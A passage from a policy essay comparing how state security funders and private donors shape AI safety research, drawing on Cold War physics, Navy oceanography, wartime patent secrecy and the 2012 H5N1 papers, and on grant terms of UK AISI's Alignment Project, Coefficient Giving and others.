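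The protection is less certain for code and models. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and an appeal panel ruled for him two to one in 1999. The appeal court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms behind an AI model but probably not its weights. A safety team might therefore have a stronger right to publish its explanation of a dangerous model than to release the model.

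Even a weak restriction can delay a paper for months. The government never won a final judgment against The Progressive, but it held up the article for half a year. A small nonprofit may also withhold a paper because it cannot afford to defend a lawsuit it would probably win.

Officials normally cannot classify a private researcher's work just because they think it is dangerous. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 limits classification to information that the government owns or controls, or that someone produces for it. Restricted nuclear data are the main exception. To classify privately funded discoveries, the NSA may therefore need to bring them under government control first, perhaps through an agreement with the company.

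British researchers have a weaker constitutional defence. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but expressly allows restrictions that are lawful and necessary for national security.

### What a grant adds to the state's existing powers

Suppose an American nonprofit uses private donations to study whether a monitoring system can detect deceptive models. It uses public models, files no patent application and handles no nuclear data. Officials could ask it to hold back a paper, but they would have few legal means to compel it.

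If the nonprofit did the same study with a grant from Britain's Alignment Project, it would not need the government's consent under the published terms to publish its own results. The grant would give the government other controls, such as a licence to use the work and the power to end the funding at short notice.

An American defence contract could change a researcher's legal position much more. If it contained the disclosure clause and no official had classed the project as fundamental research, the contracting officer could refuse permission to publish without a court order. The courts have also been more willing to enforce restrictions that someone agreed to in writing, as they did against the former CIA officer Frank Snepp. The contract would also extend the government's general powers over the work, because the unpublished results would lose their export exemption and the government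 could more easily classify work produced for it. These are all drawbacks of the contract, even where the restriction comes from a law that the contract does not mention.

The Atomic Energy Act would apply to a team that tests models for nuclear weapons knowledge even if a philanthropist paid for everything, so the act's restrictions are not a drawback of public money. Working with the government might even let the team publish more. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, for example, were able to describe publicly how they built their nuclear classifier. A privately funded team working alone would have had to guess which details were secret.

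## What security funding did to earlier fields of research

Security bodies have paid for AI safety research for only about three years, which is too short to show whether they change what a field studies and publishes. Physics, oceanography, industrial invention and influenza research have longer records. In each, a government with security interests may have affected the choice of topics, the release of results and who could take part. Nobody assigned researchers to military and civilian funders at random, so people studying these fields had to use other comparisons. Only physics and oceanography show what happened when security bodies paid for most of the research. The invention and influenza cases concern government control over results, whoever paid for them.

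### American physics after 1945

The historian Paul Forman argued in "Behind quantum electronics" (1987) that military money had turned American physics towards the military's ends. He counted whatever he could, including papers, members of the physics society and, above all, budgets. Kaiser (2020) summarised the results in a lecture at MIT. American spending on basic physics research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96% of the money in 1949 and 98% in 1954. Congress had created NSF, a civilian funder, in 1950, but it was too small to change the balance by 1954.

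Forman concluded that physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy" (quoted in Wang's *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, 1995). A physicist could choose every experiment and still follow the military's priorities, because those priorities determined which kinds of experiment had money, equipment and jobs.

Daniel Kevles, another historian, replied in 1990 with *Cold war and hot physics*. In the abstract, he describes a field that flourished under defence patronage, growing in microelectronics, which had obvious military uses, and also in high-energy particle physics, which had few. Kevles called this a diversification of physics. According to Wang, he also thought that most physicists welcomed their place in the national security system, especially after the Korean War began.

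Forman's figures show who paid for physics, but not what physicists would have studied with other money. When 98% of the funding comes from defence agencies, there is almost no civilian-funded physics to compare it with. The percentages also count the Atomic Energy Commission as a defence agency. It ran the nuclear weapons complex, but it was formally civilian and also paid for most of the large particle accelerators. Kevles's evidence is limited because physicists whose careers depended on defence money could be content with it even if it had changed the direction of their field.

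The two-mile accelerator at Stanford, which Wang studied in the archives, gives each historian some support. In 1957 Stanford asked three agencies for $78 million to build it and $14 million a year to run it. The proposal offered little justification beyond the machine's value to particle physics, which suggests that physicists expected the government to pay for what interested them. One of the project's leaders, Wolfgang Panofsky, also consulted for the president's science advisers while they were considering the proposal. The physicists got the machine they wanted, but President Eisenhower backed it in 1959 as a demonstration of American scientific strength after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

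Stanford's physicists preferred funding from the Office of Naval Research to funding from the Atomic Energy Commission, because the Navy's office tended to leave universities alone, while the civilian commission had a reputation for micromanaging. A military funder therefore does not necessarily supervise research more closely than a civilian one.

Secrecy seems to have split physicists' work into open and secret parts more than it stopped them from publishing. Physics Today's *Cold War science* describes a 2015 article by Benjamin Wilson, who traced nonlinear optics to a hope in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. The field's founders did secret research for defence contractors alongside open research at leading universities. Outsiders could read the open research but could not see the problems that had prompted it.

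The effect on who could take part was harsher. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* lists loyalty oaths, FBI investigations, clearance hearings, and visa refusals for foreign scientists trying to enter the country and Americans trying to leave it. Kaiser found an advertisement for a physics instructor at the US Naval Academy that limited applicants to white American men. Women's share of undergraduate physics degrees fell from about 16% in the 1930s to 4% after the war. At least some of that fall had causes other than defence funding. The law that paid for veterans' education brought many men into universities, and prejudice was common in departments whoever funded them.

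### Oceanography and the US Navy

The Navy was the main funder of American oceanography for several decades, and at first almost the only one. In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian Naomi Oreskes asked whether this changed the content of the science. She wrote detailed case studies, mainly from the archives of the leading oceanographic institutions, so her book has no percentages comparable to Forman's.

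Her best evidence is about the choice of research topics. The Navy needed to know how sound travels under water so that it could use sonar and hide submarines from it. Sudden changes in temperature with depth bend sound, so the Navy paid for research on them, and that work contributed to an important theory of deep-ocean circulation. Marine life mattered much less to the Navy. Science News' *A new book explores how military funding shaped the science of oceanography* gives the example of Frederick Aldrich, who in 1965 proposed looking for giant squid with Alvin, a submersible the Navy had paid for, but the search did not take place.

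The neglect of biology caused problems for oceanographers decades later, when they proposed after the Cold War to track the warming of the sea by sending loud pulses of sound across it. Marine biologists and members of the public objected that the noise might harm whales and other mammals. According to *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the opposition surprised the oceanographers, and they had little credible evidence to answer it with because they had worked without biologists for so long.

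Secrecy also helped delay the acceptance of plate tectonics, according to Oreskes's account as summarised in Watkins and Ohnesorge's 2023 review of her book. The Navy classified detailed maps of the seafloor, and scientists who had seen them could not discuss them with the rest of the field. Some mapmakers got round the rules by publishing the same data at a coarser resolution, which showed only the seafloor's overall shape. Only American citizens could get clearances, so foreign oceanographers could not see the original maps.

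The strongest objections to Oreskes's thesis come from Melbourne Briscoe's 2021 review in *Oceanography*. Briscoe spent about 16 years as a manager at the Office of Naval Research, so he knows the system from the inside and has a reason to defend it. He accuses Oreskes of picking cases to suit her thesis and of confusing the effects of classification with those of funding. He recalls that the office looked for the best scientists and let them do what they wanted. He says that when he was a researcher in the early 1970s, officials made up the "military relevance" of his projects after approving them. Two well-known oceanographers feared that the Navy would direct their work, but to his knowledge it never did.

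Briscoe's account is convincing about individual scientists but less so about the field. He also argues that nobody can fund everything and that the Navy reasonably chose broad areas such as physical oceanography and geophysics. That choice could leave marine biology short of money even if every physical oceanographer was free. He is right to separate classification from funding, since a civilian grant would not have declassified the Navy's maps. He accepts that classifying the maps held back some research.

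Another reason Oreskes distrusts scientists' memories is that many accounts of Alvin present it as a product of scientific curiosity and leave out its first three years of military missions. She thinks oceanographers preferred to remember themselves as independent, though Briscoe replies that those accounts were about the scientific dives. Her own sources are also incomplete, because she did not seek a security clearance to study the Navy's side of the story. A clearance would have allowed the government to review and censor her book.

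### Secret patents in the Second World War

Patents allow a much better comparison, though many of the inventions were not government-funded. The US patent office began issuing secrecy orders in July 1940, eleven years before the Invention Secrecy Act, and issued about 11,200 during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. At the peak, officials put between a quarter and a third of applications in the broad category that included radar under secrecy orders. Almost all the orders ended on 30 November 1945.

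This sudden end made the research possible, because an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for years while one from 1945 was secret for only a few months. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, then checked whether those kept secret longer did worse. A simpler comparison would have been misleading because officials picked out the more important inventions; secret patents eventually received over one and a half times as many citations as similar patents.

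Gross measured follow-on invention mainly by whether later patents cited the earlier one. Patent examiners added most citations in those years, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related, whether or not the second inventor had read about the first. Among firms and inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940, after allowing for the trend among similar patents. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern.

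The loss seems to have been temporary. The difference was clearest in patents filed three or four years after the original and faded among later ones, which suggests that inventors missed a round of improvements and then caught up. Gross found a similar pattern when he tracked the later use of 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war. He also searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. Almost no chemical terms from secret patents appeared there in 1944 or 1946, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

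Secrecy orders also changed what firms worked on. Firms that received many orders in a technology were more likely to stop patenting in it, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without a government research contract reacted most. Citations to contractors' inventions did not measurably fall, perhaps because contractors could get permission to share secrets with military suppliers.

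The programme did keep inventions secret. Words from the secret patents suddenly became more common in both patents and books in 1945, when the secrecy orders began to end. A government that wanted to hide radar from Germany could reasonably have accepted the loss of a few years of improvements.

The study misses the earliest follow-on inventions because the patent office began printing citations only in 1947. Firms that stopped patenting may also have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets, though Gross doubts this because large firms, which would find it easier, reacted less. The citation effect was limited to whether a patent received one or two citations, and he found no clear effect on whether it became highly cited.

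### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The teams wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a human pandemic. The US National Institutes of Health, a civilian health agency, paid for both studies.

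| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | Fouchier announces his result at a conference in Malta |
| December 2011 | A US advisory board recommends publishing both papers without certain details |
| Early 2012 | Influenza researchers announce a 60-day pause in such experiments |
| February 2012 | A World Health Organization meeting recommends full publication |
| 7 March 2012 | A Dutch minister tells parliament that Fouchier needs an export permit |
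| 30 March 2012 | The US board reverses its advice |
| 27 April 2012 | The Dutch government grants the permit |
| 2 May 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper |
| 22 June 2012 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper |

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025) notes that the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), had no legal authority over publication. But the National Institutes of Health agreed with its advice, and both journals held the papers back, as CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported. For several months, the board's review worked much like a requirement for approval before publication.

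NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains why the board changed its mind. It had first feared that the papers would let someone build a dangerous virus. By March it had received revised manuscripts, new data and a classified briefing, and most members concluded that the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations might help health officials watch for a pandemic strain, and that withholding the papers could damage international cooperation. The board was unanimous about Kawaoka's paper but split 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. The minority thought that his data could be misused in the near term and that existing surveillance was too weak for the data to be of much use.

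Editors and officials had wanted a compromise in which only scientists and health officials with a good reason would see the full methods, but nobody had a system for this. NSABB called the need for one "critical". Without one, redaction was hard to defend, because it would also have withheld the details from people trying to prevent a pandemic.

The Dutch government then treated sending the paper to an American journal as an export of controlled technology, which required a permit. According to slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, officials thought the permit was the only instrument they had. Exporting without one carried up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000. Fouchier applied under protest. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) attributes the seven weeks between the two papers to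 the permit, but this probably overstates its effect because the US board had also asked Fouchier for scientific clarifications.

Fouchier's institution challenged the permit requirement in court and lost in 2013. According to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (2017), the judges held that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, so the work was not exempt as "basic scientific research", and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their research was basic. An appeal court set the decision aside on procedural grounds in June 2015, without settling whether the exemption applied. Britain has kept the same EU exemption in its own law, and the judges' reasoning gives AI evaluators there a further reason not to rely on it.

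The effect on scientists' choice of topic is harder to measure. The researchers' pause, planned for 60 days, lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* (2025) argues that cautious oversight and public hostility still deter scientists from studying altered flu viruses. This is the opinion of researchers in the field, who attribute the hostility to the COVID-19 pandemic, so it is hard to say how much of the effect began in 2012.

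No one in the dispute was excluded because of their nationality, but the rules differed by location. Both teams had American public funding, and only the team in the Netherlands needed a permit to publish.

### How far these cases carry over to AI safety

A security funder's effect on the choice of topics depends heavily on its share of the field's funding. Defence agencies paid for nearly all basic physics, and for years an oceanographer whom the Navy turned down had almost no other source of money. Security bodies supply a far smaller share of the funding for AI safety, where private donors give much more. Other funders may still support the topics that UK AISI dropped in 2025, although few of the largest donors concentrate on bias or the effects of AI on work. Control of equipment may be a closer parallel to the Navy's position. Biologists could not look for squid without the submersible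 Alvin, and outside safety researchers cannot study an unreleased model without its developer's permission. If governments and companies agree between themselves who gets that access, they could influence the choice of topics without paying for much research.

Late requests for restraint should work less well in AI than they did for the influenza papers in 2012. Those papers were waiting at two journals whose editors were willing to hold them. AI researchers often post their own papers online, and others can copy and test the results within days. An advisory board that took three months to reach a view would usually be too late. Officials who want control therefore have a reason to seek it earlier, through a contract, a clearance or the terms of access to a model. NSABB learned a similar lesson from its own experience and recommended that funders identify dangerous research near the start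 of a project.

Delay would also do more harm where it succeeded in keeping findings secret. If a paper about one model's weaknesses were held for six months, the model could be off the market before the paper appeared. A general method for monitoring AI systems would keep more of its value, but other teams would have to work without it in the meantime, as inventors did during the war. The benefit of secrecy is also less certain than it was in Gross's study. Companies may be able to keep findings from unreleased models secret for a while, as with the cryptography research of 2026, but outsiders can independently find weaknesses in a model that anyone can download.

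Sensitive details are sometimes easier to restrict in AI safety than in influenza research. Health officials all over the world had a claim to see the H5N1 mutations, whereas a flaw in a company's model may concern only that company until it fixes it. A research team can send the company the full details and publish the rest of its findings. This is less useful for flaws that affect many models or that nobody knows how to fix.

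Limits on who can take part carry over most directly to AI safety, since American clearances still go almost entirely to citizens and many AI safety researchers are foreign. The historical evidence shows that such rules excluded people, but it does not measure how much worse the research became. Gross found that small firms without government contracts reacted most to secrecy orders on patents, which is a warning for independent nonprofits, though these orders are much blunter than most grant terms.

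The benefits are uncertain too. Defence money made physics and oceanography much larger, and many scientists had no comparable alternative. Private donors already support AI safety, so the gain from each government award depends more on whether it pays for work those donors would not fund.

Asking grantees whether they feel free would be a weak test of a security funder's influence because, as Watkins and Ohnesorge point out, a dominant funder can also affect how scientists describe their own motives. UK AISI could allow a better test by releasing the first and final versions of Alignment Project proposals, with applicants' consent. Independent reviewers could then see which research questions changed while UK AISI staff were helping to refine the proposals.

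## Comparing state conditions with donor influence

Until funders release evidence of that kind, anyone comparing governments with donors has to rely on their published terms and a few recorded decisions.

### Choosing topics

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, is the main source of Coefficient Giving's money. In June 2024 the foundation announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and that by default it would take on no new causes in the near term. Its leaders felt stretched too thin, and the decision was "not reflective of the value" of the grantees' work. The staff who had recommended the grants did not make the decision.

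Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) published a list of the abandoned topics, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the losses contributors described were in animal welfare. One contributor also speculated that the research group Rethink Priorities had lost significant funding for work on whether digital systems could be sentient. Another donor promised to keep the group's insect welfare work going through 2026. In October 2025, Good Ventures became willing to consider funding research on digital minds again.

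Contributors also argued about whether the funder avoided groups associated with the American right. One was sure it did, another flatly denied it, and a third pointed to an earlier grant to a criminal justice centre at the American Conservative Union. They had no published rule to consult, so they could not settle the question.

When Peter Kyle removed bias from UK AISI's remit in 2025, he named the topic, gave Parliament his reasons and said which other programmes would cover it. Critics therefore knew what to object to, though they did not get the decision reversed. In both cases someone above the researchers dropped a topic without first asking those who worked on it, but only the minister had to defend the choice in public.

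Donors also restrict political work, but less uniformly than the British government. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) rules out research whose outcomes focus on advocating a specific policy or law. Coefficient can fund projects that involve lobbying, whereas the Alignment Project's agreement forbids grantees to charge lobbying to the grant.

### Choosing people

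Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a staff investigator identifies a promising person or group, has a first conversation and asks senior colleagues whether to continue. A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the candidate's time. The investigator then makes the case to senior leaders, who decide. An outside partner does legal checks and gives formal approval, but more than 99.5% of proposed grants that reach this stage are funded. Some senior staff can also recommend grants from a small pool without the standard approval.

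This process favours people the staff already know or can easily hear about. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many team members belong to, or have close personal ties with, communities that benefit from its grants. The policy is meant to handle those ties openly and fairly, but it doesn't help a good researcher nobody on the staff has met. Coefficient also pays to recruit and train newcomers, so it influences who enters the field as well as who can stay in it.

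The Alignment Project gave applicants it didn't already know a better chance. According to the AI Security Institute, it received at least 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101 applications. About one in eight therefore passed the first stage, and six in ten of those won a grant. According to the institute's guidance to applicants, its research sponsors judged the quality of first-stage applications, and outside reviewers assessed the full proposals. Government staff therefore had a large say in the stage that eliminated most applicants.

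The open competition required lead applicants to have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole grant, which excluded most doctoral students from leading a project. The institute offered to look for hosts for independent researchers, whereas Coefficient can pay individuals directly.

A donor can also act much faster than a state, even when the grant is large. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the grant the funder's biggest for technical AI safety so far. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that it was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. The Alignment Project, by contrast, opened in July 2025 and announced its first awards almost seven months later. Speed matters to researchers who expect very powerful AI within a few years. But one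 donor's quick judgement created a large new employer in a small field, and no rival group had a chance to compete for the money.

### Controlling publication

Donors rarely claim a veto over papers. The *Sample Terms and Conditions* of the Gates Foundation, a large philanthropy better known for global health, requires open access for journal articles and allows a grantee to delay publication only to seek a patent, and only for a reasonable period. Coefficient Giving's guidance is more relaxed. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* lets researchers choose whether to name the funder in a paper. Coefficient Giving also lets grantees announce an award without review if they follow its guidelines.

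Some private funders require more openness than a safety researcher may want. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* sets out the terms that Google's charitable arm attached to its share of a joint call for research on interactions among AI agents. Recipients must release any code within three months of creating it, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. They may not patent inventions, and their projects must comply with Google's AI principles. Researchers who build a tool for attacking AI agents could therefore have to release it even if they would prefer to keep it private.

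Donors usually influence speech through their decisions about the next grant, as when the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew its recommendation over a recipient's public statements. The recipient could still repeat the statements and seek funding elsewhere.

A government can use the same pressure. Where a contract or the law allows, it can also forbid publication and prosecute people who disclose secrets. No donor has comparable power, so the state is clearly the greater threat to publication.

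### Continuing and ending support

A funder's working terms determine how often it can put pressure on a team, and these terms differ a good deal among Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Security Institute.

| Term | Coefficient | Schmidt Sciences | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Usually before work begins | One year at a time | Monthly, after the work |
| Reporting | Usually check-ins, often every six months | Yearly narrative and financial report | Typically monthly calls, plus milestone reports |
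| Overheads | For universities, at most 10% of direct costs | At most 10% of the award | Shared costs that directly support the project |
| Extra time | On request, if approved | Case by case, not guaranteed | Team must finish by the agreed date |
| Further money | New investigation | Depends on progress | Possible, not guaranteed |

Coefficient usually pays its grantees in advance, so it has the most influence when a grant comes up for renewal. The British government pays in arrears, which gives it influence every month.

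Schmidt Sciences falls between the two. It funds large projects through a series of one-year gifts and states that later years are "not assured". When applicants asked whether they could offer young researchers only one-year contracts, Schmidt replied that it could pay several years in advance for particular posts where the law or a university's rules required it. Its gifts come with a simple letter instead of a full contract, which saves lawyers' time but doesn't make the researcher's job more secure.

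Even a very large private grant can be conditional. Of Resolution's $160 million, $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient is also Resolution's only funder at the start, though Resolution says it will seek a mix of funders once it has shown some success. Until then, the whole organisation would be at risk if Coefficient changed its mind.

Changes of ministers and departments also make governments unstable funders, but elections and reshuffles are public events that a grantee can see coming. Good Ventures told the affected grantees before it made its general announcement, but outsiders had little warning that its priorities would change.

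### Explaining decisions and hearing complaints

Coefficient is fairly open about what it funds. By default it publishes basic information about every grant, including its reasons for making it, usually without showing the grantee the text first. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, an older statement, explains that the organization withholds some grants for safety or privacy, or because publicity might help a grantee's opponents on a contentious political issue. Readers can therefore learn a great deal about its research grants from its website, but less about its political ones.

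The British state publishes more of its rules than private donors do. Anyone can read the Alignment Project's criteria and contract. The UK government's *Grant Funding Agreement* (2025), the standard model for departments, has separate sections on auditing, transparency and conflicts of interest. The National Audit Office examines departments' spending for Parliament, committees can question ministers, and citizens can request records under freedom of information law. American tax law requires foundations to disclose their grants, but outsiders cannot make a donor explain why it rejected an application.

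These rights weaken when a government invokes national security, as Protect Democracy found when it sued to obtain the American testing framework. A donor can also withhold its reasons, but it can't punish someone else for revealing them.

Neither kind of funder gives rejected applicants much chance to appeal. Coefficient offers a confidential complaints line, run by an independent company, for possible breaches of ethical or professional standards, but a complaint that it misjudged a proposal does not clearly qualify. The Alignment Project gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback. It offered an email address for concerns about a research sponsor and invited applicants to revise their proposals for a later round, which has not taken place.

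Public pressure can achieve more than either procedure. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that a publicly funded cybersecurity programme had used AI to reject half of its applications before anyone read them. Ten days later CRANE, which ran the call, promised to reassess every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). The mistake attracted attention because it affected many people in the same way, whereas a single researcher with a poor review could not expect press coverage.

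British researchers can also ask a court to review a public body's decision. Judges check whether officials acted lawfully and fairly, but seldom decide whether a proposal deserved money. Cases can take years, as Ron Fouchier's institution found in the Dutch courts. This remedy is worth having for a university but is of little use to a nonprofit that needs to pay salaries next month.

### Whether the exchange is a good one

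The first argument against replacing donors with the state is that a government can restrict research in more ways. A donor can only withhold its own money. When Good Ventures withdrew from insect welfare, another funder stepped in, and the researchers could go on publishing. A security-minded government can withhold money and also impose secrecy, nationality rules and a narrower list of topics.

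Public funding is also too small to replace Coefficient, the main donor. A laboratory that accepts a government award will usually still need Coefficient's money, so it may face limits from both. Resolution expects that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market flotation may bring an "enormous influx" of philanthropy. This would weaken Coefficient's dominance, although much of the new money would come from the success of the companies whose products safety researchers study.

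Geoffrey Irving, the departing chief scientist of UK AISI, described government work much more favourably in *Reflections on AISI* (May 2026). Irving had once thought that most useful safety research belonged inside AI companies, but came to see this as a mistake. Irving thinks that company safety teams tend to pursue a narrow set of strategies, and that the institute's work is sometimes valuable because it is independent and sometimes because it is done inside government. Irving also found that friction with the rest of government had decreased because good results earned the staff more freedom.

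Irving planned to remain an adviser and was encouraging readers to apply, so his account is a sympathetic one, and it describes the freedom of staff rather than grantees. The Alignment Project's record is better evidence about outside researchers. Applicants from hundreds of institutions could read the criteria and apply without knowing anyone at a foundation. Under the standard terms, the winners could publish their results without asking permission. For an economist who had never worked on alignment, the competition may have been the easiest way into the field.

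Whether state or donor funding is better depends mostly on the kind of award. A British grant for theoretical alignment research frees researchers from a donor's tastes, but it comes with short notice and payment in arrears. An American defence contract with no written finding that the work is fundamental research is a bad choice for anyone who wants to publish openly, unless it brings data or access that no donor could supply. The British security remit offers little for a study of discrimination, because UK AISI no longer invites such work.

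Many people in the field would prefer not to choose between state and donor funding. A laboratory with five funders can survive the loss of one, and can refuse a condition it dislikes. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents FAR.AI's varied backing as a sign of a growing independent institution. Its main supporters in 2025 included philanthropies, the research centre CSET and a fund supported by the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum. Good Ventures also said it hoped its withdrawal would eventually lead to "more diversified bases of funding".

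The argument for mixing funders is sound as long as they decide separately and their money does not come from the same few wealthy donors. Mixing also takes time, since each funder may want its own reports and set its own limit on overheads. A group of four people might reasonably choose to depend more on one funder in return for less paperwork.

### The Alignment Project as a mixed fund

By August 2026 the AI Security Institute listed 16 backers of the Alignment Project, including itself. Five are government bodies or public funders from Britain, Canada and Australia. Four are companies: OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Most of the others are philanthropies or private investment funds, including Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The backers contribute in different ways, and the UK government invited partners to offer grants, cloud computing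 or venture capital.

Mixed funding gave researchers resources that a government grant alone might not have provided, such as access to large amounts of computing power. It also added conditions, because a proposal first had to fit a security institute's remit and could then face each backer's own criteria and publication rules. The AI Security Institute warned companies that they would face additional terms from the funding partners. If a company received investment instead of a grant, the funder would own part of it and have more lasting influence than most grant agreements provide.

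Applicants could not tell from the application guidance whether one backer's low score could block a proposal that another wanted to support. If each backer could block projects, the fund would support a narrower range of work than any of them would alone, whereas if one backer's support was enough, the range would be broader.

Company money raises a further difficulty, because OpenAI helps to pay for a programme run by UK AISI, which also tests OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, and that outsiders should pursue ideas the leading laboratories do not. OpenAI gave its share of the fund on that basis. An intermediary, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps to administer the money, which is sensible because it puts some distance between the company and the researchers. No document shows that OpenAI's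 connection with UK AISI influenced an award.

Such ties are growing. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory under a British plan of October 2026. A government that depends on AI companies for its research facilities may find it harder to publish bad news about them.

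The fund's short history also shows that having many backers does little to ensure continuity. In February 2026 the UK government announced a second round for that summer, and in March the AI Security Institute still expected it. By August the institute thought a similar programme was unlikely that year, which left anyone who had prepared a proposal in the spring without a round to enter.

Irving announced in May that he was moving back to California for family reasons. In June, Irving and other members of the institute's alignment team founded Resolution with researchers from the nonprofit Timaeus. The prime minister broke up the institute's parent department in July. Any of these events could have made a second round harder to run, but neither the institute nor Resolution has said that they caused the delay.

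Sixteen organisations supplied money or other support, but one institute with a small alignment team ran the competition. When that institute changed its plans, the round did not open, whatever the other backers might have wanted. A mixed fund needs more than one body able to run it if it is to survive a change of staff or minister.

Resolution chose to be independent of AI companies partly because its founders might need to "yell" if they found that alignment was very difficult. They did not describe this independence as an escape from government. They plan to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused, and they expect to need strong security to get access to the most advanced models. They also recognise that an AI company may not be the only one deciding who gets that access. A donor-funded laboratory could therefore still need a government's approval to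 use those models.

### Designs that limit both kinds of power

Britain has long used research councils to try to separate public money from political control. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to have regard to the Haldane principle when they fund the councils through UKRI. The principle holds that decisions on individual proposals are best made after experts have evaluated them. Ministers still set budgets and broad priorities, so they can leave a subject short of money without rejecting any applications.

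UK AISI used part of this model in 2024. *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* announced a scheme in partnership with UKRI, but the institute kept the final choice of projects. A stricter version would have let a council choose the winners and left the institute to advise on which problems mattered. That would have made it harder for a minister to steer individual awards, but might also have produced research that officials found less useful. Distance from ministers also does not guarantee careful review of proposals, since the cybersecurity call that used AI to reject applications had UKRI funding.

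A pooled fund can limit the reach of a single funder's conditions by letting applicants decline them. In the joint call that included Google's money, researchers could reject Google's terms on the application form and remain eligible for funding from Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. They knew before applying which funder set which condition. The Alignment Project could do the same with little effort by publishing each backer's criteria and letting applicants opt out of particular backers.

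Applicants cannot opt out of every restriction. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* forbids lobbying and political activity in every project under the call, whichever funder pays. If all the funders in a pool agree on a restriction, an applicant who dislikes it has to look for funding outside the pool.

AI companies currently test their own models or choose the firms that do. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to companies. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system. Auditors would have less reason to please a company, because it could not choose a more lenient auditor next time.

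The plan depends on companies agreeing to join, and those with the most to hide have little reason to. The clearinghouse would also be a government body, and the federation itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It wants Congress to give agencies a role in overseeing private auditors, which would put some distance between politicians and individual tests. But an administration that controlled the clearinghouse could still pressure it over whom to accredit.

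The proposal concerns audits, but its main idea would also apply to research grants. Donors, companies and governments could pay into a fund and let a panel that none of them controlled choose the projects. They would have to give up their separate scoring, and some would probably contribute less. Coefficient could no longer back an unusual idea in six weeks, and a security ministry could no longer be sure that the money served its needs. Such a fund would therefore work best alongside direct grants, supporting people whom neither a donor nor a ministry would have chosen.

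## Accepting, renegotiating, splitting or refusing an award

A research group that has been offered an award can't wait for such a fund. It can ask for better terms, move the restricted work into a separate agreement, or refuse the award. Before choosing, it needs to know exactly what the funder could stop it from publishing.

### Getting the publication rule in writing

Before signing, the group should ask who has the final say if it and the funder disagree about a paper, and should get the answer in writing rather than rely on an informal understanding with an official. MIT's *In the Public Interest* (2002), a faculty committee's report on restricted research, warned that professors sometimes felt pressed into handshake agreements with sponsors. Some limited access to results, and others concerned which students were suitable for a project. An unwritten promise of this kind can cause an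 American laboratory to lose its export exemption.

A university that wants restrictions removed from an award should get its answer from whoever has the power to refuse the change. AAU/COGR Task Force's *Restrictions on Research Awards*, a 2004 report for two American university associations, describes a university that told its industrial partner from the start that it could not accept limits on publication or on foreign researchers, but the subcontract contained both. The university spent seven months negotiating new publication wording, and then the Defense Department insisted that no foreigners take part. By the time of the report, the university seemed likely to reject the award, worth several million dollars.

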